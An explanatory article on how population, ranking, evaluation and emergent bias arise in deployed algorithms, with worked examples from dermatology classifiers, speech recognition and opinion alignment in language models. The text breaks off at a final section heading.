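# Population, ranking, evaluation and emergent bias: how deployed algorithms go wrong when they meet their users

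## What are population, ranking, evaluation and emergent bias?

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's systematic and unfair treatment of some people compared with others. Some of it comes from existing prejudices that programmers bring to the software, knowingly or not. But a carefully written program can also start treating its users unfairly after release, because its data came from people unlike them (population bias), users click on whatever is listed first (ranking bias), the developers tested it on the wrong cases (evaluation bias), or the world has changed since (emergent bias).

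Population bias is a difference between the people represented in a system's data and its target population, the people who use the system or have it used on them. Ranking bias is people's tendency to choose items placed higher in a list, regardless of the items' merit. The technical literature mostly calls it position bias. Evaluation bias is a misleading judgement of a system caused by test cases, measures or settings that do not match the system's use. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users, the state of knowledge or the prevailing values differ from what the designers assumed.

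A hypothetical example shows all four biases. Suppose a city clinic puts a symptom checker on its website. For each visitor's symptoms, the program lists five possible causes and recommends coming in today, booking an appointment or staying at home. The clinic built it from its own patients' records, mostly from people under fifty, but half of the website's visitors are older, and their illnesses can look different (population bias). Visitors click on the first cause and hardly read the others, so the click log makes the first entry look like the best one even when the fourth was right (ranking bias). Before the launch, the clinic tested the checker on 1,000 old cases, 900 of them from people under fifty. It got 95% of those right and 60% of the other 100, for an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Among the real visitors, half of whom are fifty or older, its accuracy is only 77.5% (evaluation bias).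 Two years later, a new infection spreads among workers in crowded kitchens and warehouses, and the checker, whose code and data haven't changed since before the infection appeared, lists their illness as a cold (emergent bias).

### Training data, thresholds and errors

A machine-learning system picks up its patterns from examples, its training data. For the symptom checker these are old patient records with their diagnoses. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe the usual routine with a loan-approval system: out of 1,000 past cases, the developers might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions, and keep 300 back for a final test. The 300 come from the same source as the 600, so a good result on them is weak evidence about people from anywhere else. Developers may also run the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for scoring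 and comparing systems. (Suresh and Guttag call the people a system meets after release the "use population", and keep "target population" for the group its builders set out to describe.)

Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a match, an alert or a positive decision. Say that 1,000 people use the checker in a week and 50 of them need urgent care. The checker sends an alert to 40 of the 50, and also to 95 of the 950 who are fine. Those 95 are false positives, and the 10 it missed are false negatives. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, give the standard formulas, with TP and TN for true positives and true negatives:

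- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), here 95 / 950, or 10%
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), here 10 / 50, or 20%

If the clinic lowers the threshold, it might catch 48 of the 50 and alarm 285 healthy people. The false negative rate falls to 4% and the false positive rate rises to 30%. Unless the scores separate the sick from the well perfectly, no threshold removes both errors, and which error matters more depends on whose interests are considered. In the loan example, applicants worry about false negatives, because they are denied a loan they would have repaid, while the lender worries about false positives.

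How often an alert is right also depends on how many visitors need urgent care. At the original threshold, 40 of the 135 alerts are right, about 30%. If the checker is used in a place where 200 in 1,000 visitors need urgent care, and both error rates stay the same, it sends 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 67% are right. A doctor who had learned to dismiss alerts at the original location would be making a bad mistake by dismissing them at the new one.

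This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and those it now receives. If x is the system's input and y is the right answer, the joint probability P(x, y) has changed. Sometimes the mix of inputs P(x) changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when more older people visit the site. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer, as when a cough more often means the new infection. For recommendation systems, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) defines data bias in these terms, as training data whose distribution deviates from that of the test data.

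### Bias in a system in use

The idea that bias can arise in a program's use even when the program itself has none goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They drew on systems in actual use, including airline reservation displays and the computerised match between medical graduates and hospital residencies. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, summarises the framework. A computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Both conditions must hold, so a systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome is not bias in this sense, and neither is a one-off injustice.

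Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the software. The workshop report cites a finding that designers sometimes unknowingly produce software that suits males better than females. Technical bias comes from design decisions and the limits of the tools. The report's example is a punch-card voting system whose layout and long written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias arises only when real people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished.

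They divided emergent bias further by what has changed. Society may have gained knowledge that the design does not include, as with the clinic's new infection. Or the users may differ in expertise or values from the people the designers had in mind. Word processors that imitate a typewriter assume a kind of expertise, and put people at a disadvantage in countries where few ever used one. The workshop report's example of a difference in values is American educational software built around games that reward competitive, individualistic play. Students from a culture that prizes cooperation can do worse with it.

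Schools in two towns could install that software unaltered, and it could be biased in only one of them. An inspector who reads only the code can therefore find some preexisting and technical bias, but not emergent bias. To answer fully whether a program is biased, we also need to know for whom and where.

The boundary with technical bias is less clear than it looks, though. The punch-card directions did harm only because some voters had little schooling, so that harm also depended on the users. The two cases differ mostly in whether the designers could have known such facts about their users, and in an election they plainly could.

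### How later schemes redrew the lines

Machine learning's dependence on data gave researchers a reason to classify bias again. Suresh and Guttag organise their scheme by the stages of building and using a model, and they motivate it with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack model misses more cases in women, so she adds more records of women and the model improves. A co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, but adding more women to his data changes nothing. More data helped the medical model because it had been trained on too few women, but the hiring model had learned from ratings by people who marked women down, so more of those ratings could not help.

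Their seven sources of harm are historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. To define these precisely, they write the process as a chain of functions. The function s draws a sample from a population. The functions r and t turn what developers care about, such as how good a job candidate is, into something they can record, such as a rating. Training yields a prediction rule f, k scores that rule on test data, and h covers everything between the prediction and the final decision, often including a person's judgment. Representation bias lies in s or in the choice of population, measurement bias in r and t, evaluation bias in k or its test data, and deployment bias in h. Collecting more data changes only s. In the hiring case the fault was in t, and the new records were produced using the same t.

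Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, first listed 23 types of bias and described the definitions as "intertwined". Their revised version arranges the types in a loop from data to algorithm, algorithm to user, and user back to data. In a search engine, for example, people click on the top results and the engine uses those clicks as data for ranking, so the current order influences later ones. Mehrabi and colleagues place both ranking and emergent bias in the step from algorithm to user. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) adds a path from data directly to user, which covers analysts who mistake a correlation for a cause, and another from user to user, which covers people who pass on biased results.

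The US standards agency NIST drew the lines differently again. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a voluntary guidance document also known as SP 1270, divide bias into systemic, statistical and human. None of these schemes was made to hold exactly the four biases, and it shows when one tries to place them:

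| | 1996 scheme | Life-cycle scheme (2021) | NIST scheme (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population bias | emergent, if the users were not the intended ones | representation | statistical |
| Ranking bias | technical or emergent | no class of its own | human |
| Evaluation bias | no class of its own | evaluation | statistical |
| Emergent bias | emergent | representation or deployment | statistical |

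Population bias and representation bias are similar, but the second can occur without the first. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even if the sample is perfect and the users are exactly the people it describes, the model will probably do worse for pregnant patients because it has few of them to learn from. The NIST glossary, however, ties representation bias to non-random sampling, in nearly the words that Mehrabi and colleagues use for "sampling bias", and under that definition this example would not count. The two biases also need different remedies. A clinic with population bias needs records from the people it serves, whereas the 18-to-40 dataset needs more records of pregnant patients.

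Evaluation and deployment bias are harder to keep apart. For Suresh and Guttag, evaluation bias means that the benchmark does not represent the people the system will meet, and a poor choice of measure can make it worse. Deployment bias means a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it, as when courts use a tool for predicting future crime to help set the length of a sentence. Yet one of their examples of deployment bias is a study of such tools in Kentucky, where judging the tool in isolation had given people unrealistic expectations of it, which is surely a failure of evaluation too. A workable distinction is that evaluation bias is a false belief about a system and deployment bias is something people do with it. It is deployment bias if the clinic's receptionists begin to turn patients away because of the checker's advice, and evaluation bias if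 the clinic claims the checker is safe without ever having tested it with receptionists.

Emergent bias has been the most poorly defined of these terms. The NIST glossary defines it as "use of a system outside the planned domain of application" and gives concept drift the identical definition. The new infection would be concept drift in the usual technical sense, but the clinic's checker is still being used for the purpose and the people its designers planned for. The competitive learning game can disadvantage children without any change in the right answers, so the harm doesn't require concept drift. The 1996 definition of emergent bias covers both cases.

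Barr and colleagues compared research terms with those in ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI. They found population bias under "group attribution bias", a mistake in human reasoning, and evaluation bias under "coverage bias", a branch of data bias. So even with an official vocabulary, an engineer and an auditor could use different terms for the same bias.

### Systematic error and unfairness

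The disagreement over categories rests on an older ambiguity in the word "bias", which implies no blame when statisticians use it. Schwartz and colleagues give the usual statistical sense, an effect that systematically distorts a result, unlike random error, which balances out on average. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy for everyone is biased in this sense, but it is not unfair to anyone. Mehrabi and colleagues describe a model for predicting cancelled subscriptions that fails when a competitor appears at half the price. Its predictions are then badly wrong, but it would be odd to call the model unfair.

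What Suresh and Guttag call historical bias can arise even from perfectly measured and sampled data, if the world behind the data is unjust. In the survey's example, an image search for chief executives returned few women at a time when women led only 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The results reflected the facts accurately, but more data will not settle whether a search engine ought to reproduce those facts.

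Barr and colleagues distinguish bias from fairness. They note that classifiers are meant to produce some systematic differences in treatment, and that even an unwanted bias need not lead to an unfair outcome. They illustrate the difficulty of the moral question with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants were admitted. Within individual programmes there was no significant difference; women had applied more often to programmes that admitted fewer people. This does not establish that admissions were fair because, as Barr and colleagues add, a comparison within programmes leaves out unequal access to the programmes people most wanted.

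Of the four biases, only emergent bias, as Friedman and Nissenbaum define it, is always unfair. Population bias and ranking bias, as defined above, are facts about data and behaviour, and become unfair when they put someone at a disadvantage. Evaluation bias becomes unfair only when someone acts on the mistaken judgement it produces.

### The overlap between categories

The most common complaint about all these schemes, that their categories overlap, is correct. Ranking bias is the clearest case. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) classifies it as algorithmic bias. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* counts it as data bias, and Schwartz and colleagues call it human bias, a form of anchoring (the pull of whatever one sees first). *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), which applies the 1996 scheme, splits it into technical bias (the steep drop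 in visibility down the list) and emergent bias (searchers' trust that the best items are at the top). *Ethical Framework for Harnessing the Power of AI in Healthcare and Beyond* (2023) uses the term differently, to mean a skew in the ranking algorithm itself.

All the schemes except that last one describe the same chain of events, and each names the failure after a different step. A screen has to show items in some order, people trust the order, the site records their clicks, and the next version learns from them.

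This overlap is a defect for some purposes, such as counting failures by type. A claim that 40% of failures are population bias and 25% are evaluation bias would be unreliable, because the same failure could count under both. But Suresh and Guttag say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and the use they propose doesn't require them to be. They use the categories to look for the cause of a failure, which determines which repairs might work. In their example, a heart-attack model and a hiring model both perform worse for women, but more data improves only one of them. The example is constructed rather than experimental, but its logic holds.

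Several causes can occur together, and each then needs its own repair. Suppose the clinic collects records from older patients, and the checker's accuracy for them rises from 60% to 90%. Half of the real visitors are older, so overall accuracy in use would rise by 15 percentage points. Only 100 of the 1,000 patients in the old test set are older, so accuracy on that set would rise by just 3 points. A manager who saw only the second figure might well decide that the new records had not been worth the money.

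## What goes wrong when the data come from different people than the users?

The clinic's symptom checker did worse in use than in testing because more of its users were older. A system's overall error is the average of its errors in each group, weighted by each group's share of the cases:

overall error = Σ (share of group g × error in group g)

A model that gets 5% of cases wrong in group A and 25% in group B has an overall error rate of 7% on data that are 90% A and 10% B (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%). If its users are split evenly between the two groups, the overall rate rises to 15% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25%). Group B's error rate is 25% either way, but developers won't notice it if they look only at the overall score on a similarly skewed test set, as happened with face-analysis benchmarks.

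The skew may also be why B's error is so high. Training usually minimises the average error over all records. With nine records from A for every one from B, reducing A's error by one percentage point improves the average as much as reducing B's by nine, so training favours A when reducing one group's error would increase the other's.

Suresh and Guttag describe several ways this mismatch can arise. Data collected in Boston may not represent the people of Indianapolis, or the people of Boston thirty years later. Records of an infectious disease may cover only the people who seemed ill enough to need screening.

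### A different mix, or a different meaning

The clinic's older visitors differ only in their mix of inputs, but in other cases the same input has a different right answer in different groups. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, may read too high on darker skin, as *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications on healthcare* notes, and the error can delay treatment. Suppose a reading of 94% means a true level of 93% in one patient and 89% in another. A model that receives only the reading has to give both patients the same output. Training it on more records from the second patient's group would make that output fit the group better, but no single output is right for both patients.

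Mehrabi and colleagues give a similar example from diabetes care. Levels of HbA1c, the blood measure doctors use to diagnose and monitor the disease, differ in complicated ways across ethnic groups and between men and women. A single model is therefore unlikely to suit everyone, even if the data represent every group equally. Developers need to add an input that distinguishes the groups or build separate models.

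### Reweighting old records

If only the mix differs, developers can correct for it without collecting anything new. In importance weighting, each record gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

where p_target(x) is how common the input x is among the users and p_train(x) is how common it is in the training data. Since p_train(x) × w(x) = p_target(x), the weighted average error over the old records is an estimate of the plain average error over the users. Developers can apply the weights in testing, to predict the error in use, or in training, to make mistakes on under-represented people count for more.

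If users are split evenly between groups A and B, but 90% of the records come from A and 10% from B, each A record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and each B record gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. This weighting assumes that B's records resemble B's users. If the only older people in the clinic's files are very ill, giving their records more weight won't make those records resemble the healthier older people who visit a website.

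The price is precision, because half of the result now rests on 100 records. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. With 900 records from A and 100 from B, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 2,778, so the 1,000 records are worth 360. (Throwing away 800 of A's records to get an even split would leave only 200.) The same formula shows which new records would be worth the trouble:

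| Records from A | Records from B | Worth at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 360 |
| 1,800 | 100 | 379 |
| 900 | 200 | 655 |
| 990 | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | no estimate possible |

Adding another 900 records from A barely changes the total, while adding another 100 from B nearly doubles it. In the last row, p_train(x) is zero for any input that only B produces, so the formula divides by zero and there is no record to weight. The model will still make predictions for people in B by extrapolating from A, but the error in those predictions can't be measured from the data.

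Reweighting also doesn't change the diagnosis in each record, so it can't help if the same reading means different things in the two groups, or if B's records contain more wrong diagnoses.

### Skin-disease classifiers on dark skin

It can be hard to tell which of these problems a real system has. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. They sorted patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest skin) to type VI (darkest). For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave them 207 images of dark skin, 48 showing cancers, and 208 of light skin, 49 showing cancers.

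They then ran three well-known classifiers on the images. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| AUC | Developers' own test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
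| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | not tried | not tried |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. HAM 10000 had the best AUC of the three, but it classified most lesions as harmless regardless of skin tone. Its threshold came from the old data and did not suit the new images.

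Skin tone accounts for less than half of the drop in AUC, though. DeepDerm's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.61 on light skin, and was another 0.11 lower on dark skin. The Stanford lesions were probably harder cases, since a doctor had thought each one worth a biopsy, and they included uncommon diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues left those diseases out, all three classifiers improved, and ModelDerm no longer had a lower AUC on dark skin.

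Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) closed the gap in both classifiers that the team could modify. This suggests that the gap came mostly from the training data rather than from an inherent difficulty of photographing dark skin. However, the fine-tuning and test images came from the same collection, so the result may not hold at another hospital.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, also tested three training methods meant to make a model equally reliable across groups without adding new images. The gap between light and dark skin was 0.12 to 0.16 with these methods, compared with 0.11 with ordinary training. The test wasn't entirely fair, because the training images had no skin-tone labels and the methods had to use each image's source instead. Still, the result is what one would expect if the training images included hardly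 any dark skin.

The labels can also be less reliable for dark skin. Many developers train on diagnoses that dermatologists make from photographs alone. When three dermatologists judged the Stanford images, their majority vote caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. A developer who collected thousands more photographs of dark skin and had them labelled this way would add many wrong labels.

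### Skin tone or disease?

More recent studies have tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of the mix of diseases. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on some 2,250 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the leading diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists. The model was correct on 82.6% of cases like those it had trained on, but on 73.6% of cases photographed by the new clinics and 70.7% of those photographed by patients. Its errors had no significant association with age, sex or skin type, but they varied with the kind of disease, and skin infections were more common at the clinics than in the training data.

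The team then tried a series of repairs, and for the clinics' photographs these show fairly directly what reweighting can and can't do:

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Adjusting the model's scores to the new mix of diseases | 76.8% |
| Retraining on old cases, resampled to the new mix | 78.1% |
| Retraining with a random fifth of the new cases added | 74.2% |
| Retraining with a fifth of the new cases added, chosen mainly for diseases rare in the old data | 83.7% |

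Resampling is a form of reweighting, and it recovered about half of what the best repair in the table did. The rest took new images, and specifically images of what had been missing. (Google funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, reach a similar conclusion with public data. They took a model trained on skin cancers, kept its image-processing layers fixed, and fitted a simple classifier on top. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies in each category) was 0.62 on cancers and similar growths, and 0.21 on a collection mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions absent from its training data. Across this and three other models, the gap between skin-tone groups on the Stanford images was 0.10 to 0.18. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while another model did worst on the darkest.

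The two studies show that a developer who diversifies skin tones but still collects only cancers will have a poor model for a clinic that mostly sees eczema. They don't show that skin tone is unimportant. Rikhye and colleagues had only 63 cases with a recorded skin type of V or VI, so an accuracy of around 73% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Kunwor and colleagues had 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group. They also compared a two-way choice (cancer or not) with a seven-way one, so the sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

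Most other recent tests still find a gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pools earlier results and finds an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy results and found it significantly less accurate on melanoma in skin types III to VI than in I and II. That model dates from May 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a specialised model, differs by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin.

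*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their scores on the skin type each handles worst. For two medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, that was type VI, on which they scored 28.1% and 9.8%. The paper promotes a competing model, so these results call for some caution, but they would be alarming even if the true scores were twice as high.

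It is still unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to skin tone itself. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, studies of dermoscopy (skin magnification) rarely report errors separately by skin type. This makes it hard to separate the effect of pigment from the effects of the mix of lesions, the part of the body or how the picture was taken.

### The geography of medical data

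Skin tone is visible in the images, but an X-ray doesn't show which state the patient lives in, and developers may not think to ask. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reviewed medical papers published from 2015 to 2019 on diagnostic algorithms trained on American patients. It found 74 studies and identified where at least one group of patients came from in 56 of them. Of those 56, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. Pennsylvania came next with 5, Texas appeared in one, and 34 states, including Florida, appeared in none. According to Stanford HAI's account of the same research, 71% of the studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those three.

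This counts where the data came from, not how often the algorithms made mistakes. Kaushal and colleagues argue that diet, weather, income and exposure to chemicals all vary by place and could throw an algorithm off. That is plausible, but they did not test any algorithm in Florida. The risk surely depends on the task. A broken wrist probably looks much the same in Miami and San Francisco, whereas a rash may have different likely causes in the two cities. For 34 states, p_train was zero, and whether that matters depends on whether their patients produce inputs that Californians don't.

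Where training photographs were taken can affect how well a classifier works elsewhere. Suresh and Guttag describe ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on them was markedly worse at recognising subjects such as bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India.

Medical data are also concentrated in a few countries. In a review of 7,314 medical AI studies, reported by the trade publication Health Imaging, 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China. A hospital in a country with no data of its own can't tell from published accuracy figures how well a medical AI system would work there.

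### Speech recognition for Black speakers

With speech, researchers have traced errors to a particular part of the system. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, took recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and cut them into short clips. They matched the clips by the speaker's age and gender and by length, which left 2,141 from each group, 19.8 hours in all. They ran every clip through the speech-to-text systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and compared the output with human transcripts. The measure was the word error rate:

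word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the human transcript.

Averaged over the five systems, the error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, 0.41. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 0.45 and 0.23. These averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

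A speech recogniser usually combines an acoustic model, which turns sounds into candidate words, with a language model, which predicts what words are likely to come next. The team checked the language side first. The systems' vocabularies contained 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. The companies' language models were not available, so the team tried three public ones, including GPT-2. Overall, these predicted the Black speakers' words better, perhaps because those speakers used fewer different words. But some of their constructions were harder to predict. GPT-2 predicted "he a pastor", which is ordinary African American Vernacular English, far less well than "he's a pastor".

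Then the team compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". Most of the systems still had error rates about twice as high for Black speakers. Since the words were the same, the remaining differences were in pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, so the fault was probably in the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. This is an inference, because they could not inspect the companies' data.

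The main weakness of the study is that all the white speakers were from California and all the Black speakers from the East, so region could explain some of the difference. But errors also rose with the density of dialect features within the Black sample. In Rochester, New York, where speakers used few such features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the Californian figures of 0.18 and 0.15. In Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most, it was 0.38. (The Princeville interviews were also on cassette tape, which can't have helped.)

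If this diagnosis is right, more data should fix the problem in speech recognition. "Ask" and "aks" sound different but should be transcribed as the same word, so an acoustic model can learn both without getting worse at either. The figures date from 2019 and may not match the error rates of today's systems. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied African American users and found that recognition failures made them feel like outsiders.

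### What would representative data be?

Studies like these usually lead to a recommendation to collect more representative data, but people mean different things by "representative". *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the history of the term. In the 1890s the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everyone. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the idea to the sampling method instead of the sample itself. A sample could be out of proportion as long as the statistician knew each person's chance of selection and weighted the answers accordingly. In machine learning, some people call data representative when its proportions match the population's, and others when it has equal numbers from each group.

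For small groups these lead to very different datasets. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users. A proportionate test set of 1,000 records contains 20 of them, and if the model gets a quarter of their cases wrong, the estimate of that error has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a bad model from a mediocre one. If the developers take 200 records from the group instead and 800 from everyone else, the standard error falls to about 3 points. They can then weight the records back to 2% and 98% for the overall figure, which leaves an effective sample size of about 832. So oversampling a small group tells developers much more about it, with little loss of precision in the overall figure.

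Equal numbers of training images may not be enough either. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on lighter skin and another on darker skin. According to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin*, a 2025 review, each set had 150 images, and the model for lighter skin was better at telling melanoma from another common skin cancer. With sets that small, a few poor photographs could explain the difference, but the result is still a reason to check the errors in each group after evening up the numbers.

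Some developers fill gaps in their data with artificial images. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) describes training an image generator that takes age into account, then using it to produce more images of older patients when a dataset has too few. The generator still has to learn from real images what a disease looks like in those patients, so its output can supplement a small set of real images but can't replace it.

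Somebody also has to choose which characteristics the data should match, because no sample can match a population on everything at once. That choice can leave people out. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. *Middletown* called Muncie "as representative as possible" of American life but left the town's Black residents out of the results. Many readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

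Even accurate data can be used unfairly. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two thirds of the standard benefit, citing census figures that showed higher death rates. Opponents argued that death rates so soon after slavery did not predict future rates. They also argued that equal treatment was a right regardless of death rates, an objection that better sampling would not have answered.

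Finally, collecting more data can harm the people it comes from. To make a system work better for a group it serves badly, a company needs more of that group's faces, voices or medical records. Chasalow and Levy warn that collecting them can turn into surveillance or exploitation, particularly of people who are unable to refuse, and cite a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us". Protecting patients also takes work. In the dermatology studies, four dermatologists checked the Stanford images for faces, tattoos and jewellery before release, and Rikhye and colleagues limited the size of their dataset partly because staff had to remove identifying details by hand.

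Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who benefits. A patient with dark skin might gladly contribute a photograph to a tool that finds melanomas, but has little reason to help a speech recogniser that employers use to score job interviews, one of the uses that Koenecke and colleagues mention. If enough people in a group refuse, p_train for that group stays near zero, and the developers should say that they don't know how well the system works for it.

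## Whose language and opinions do chatbots reflect?

A skin-disease classifier involves two populations, the patients in its training photographs and the patients at the clinic, while a chatbot involves three. The first is the people who wrote its training text. The second is the raters, who judge the model's answers so that further training can favour the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The third is the users, who include children and people in distress, and who become raters themselves if a company trains on their approval.

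A gap between any two of these populations can bias the output. If few of the authors wrote the way the users do, the model will predict the users' language badly, as GPT-2 did with "he a pastor". If the raters differ from the users, the model learns to give answers that suit the raters rather than the users. If the raters differ from the authors, the ratings move the model away from views it learned from the text. The model can then reflect the views of users who resemble the authors less well after the second stage of training than it did after the first.

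### Measuring opinion alignment

Researchers test whose opinions a model gives by asking it questions from opinion polls, because pollsters already know how different groups answered them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with how 60 demographic groups had answered.

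Their measure uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps along the answer scale that would turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N answers,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale. The overall score is the average over all questions. Here is an invented question about how much people worry about crime:

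| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | |
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0.57 |

The distance comes from adding up each row from the left and comparing the running totals. The model's are 70, 90 and 100, and group A's are 50, 80 and 90. They differ by 20, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 0.4 steps. 1 − 0.4/3 is 0.87. For group B, the differences add up to 1.3 steps.

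The score depends on the order of the answers. If everyone in a group worried a great deal, a model that always chose "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score.

The models without RLHF or similar tuning came closest to Americans with lower incomes and moderate politics. The OpenAI models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. For example, the untuned model davinci scored 0.80 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 with those earning $100,000 or more, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.69 and 0.71. The order reversed, but the gap between income groups was small in both models. The tuned model was also further from everyone, which was a bigger change. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer,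 while members of real groups disagree even when the group leans one way.

The tuned models' profile resembled that of the raters OpenAI had described in a published account, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The link is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated its production models. Raters also can't be the whole explanation, since the untuned models matched people over 65 poorly too.

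In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to countries with GlobalOpinionQA, their dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They scored the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the answers. They tested one Anthropic model, whose training text was mostly English and whose raters were mainly North American. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

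The model's answers were closest to those of Americans but could still be far from them. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The amount of RLHF training made little difference to which countries the model resembled, which suggests that the pattern more likely comes from the text it learned from.

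### Newer models and European users

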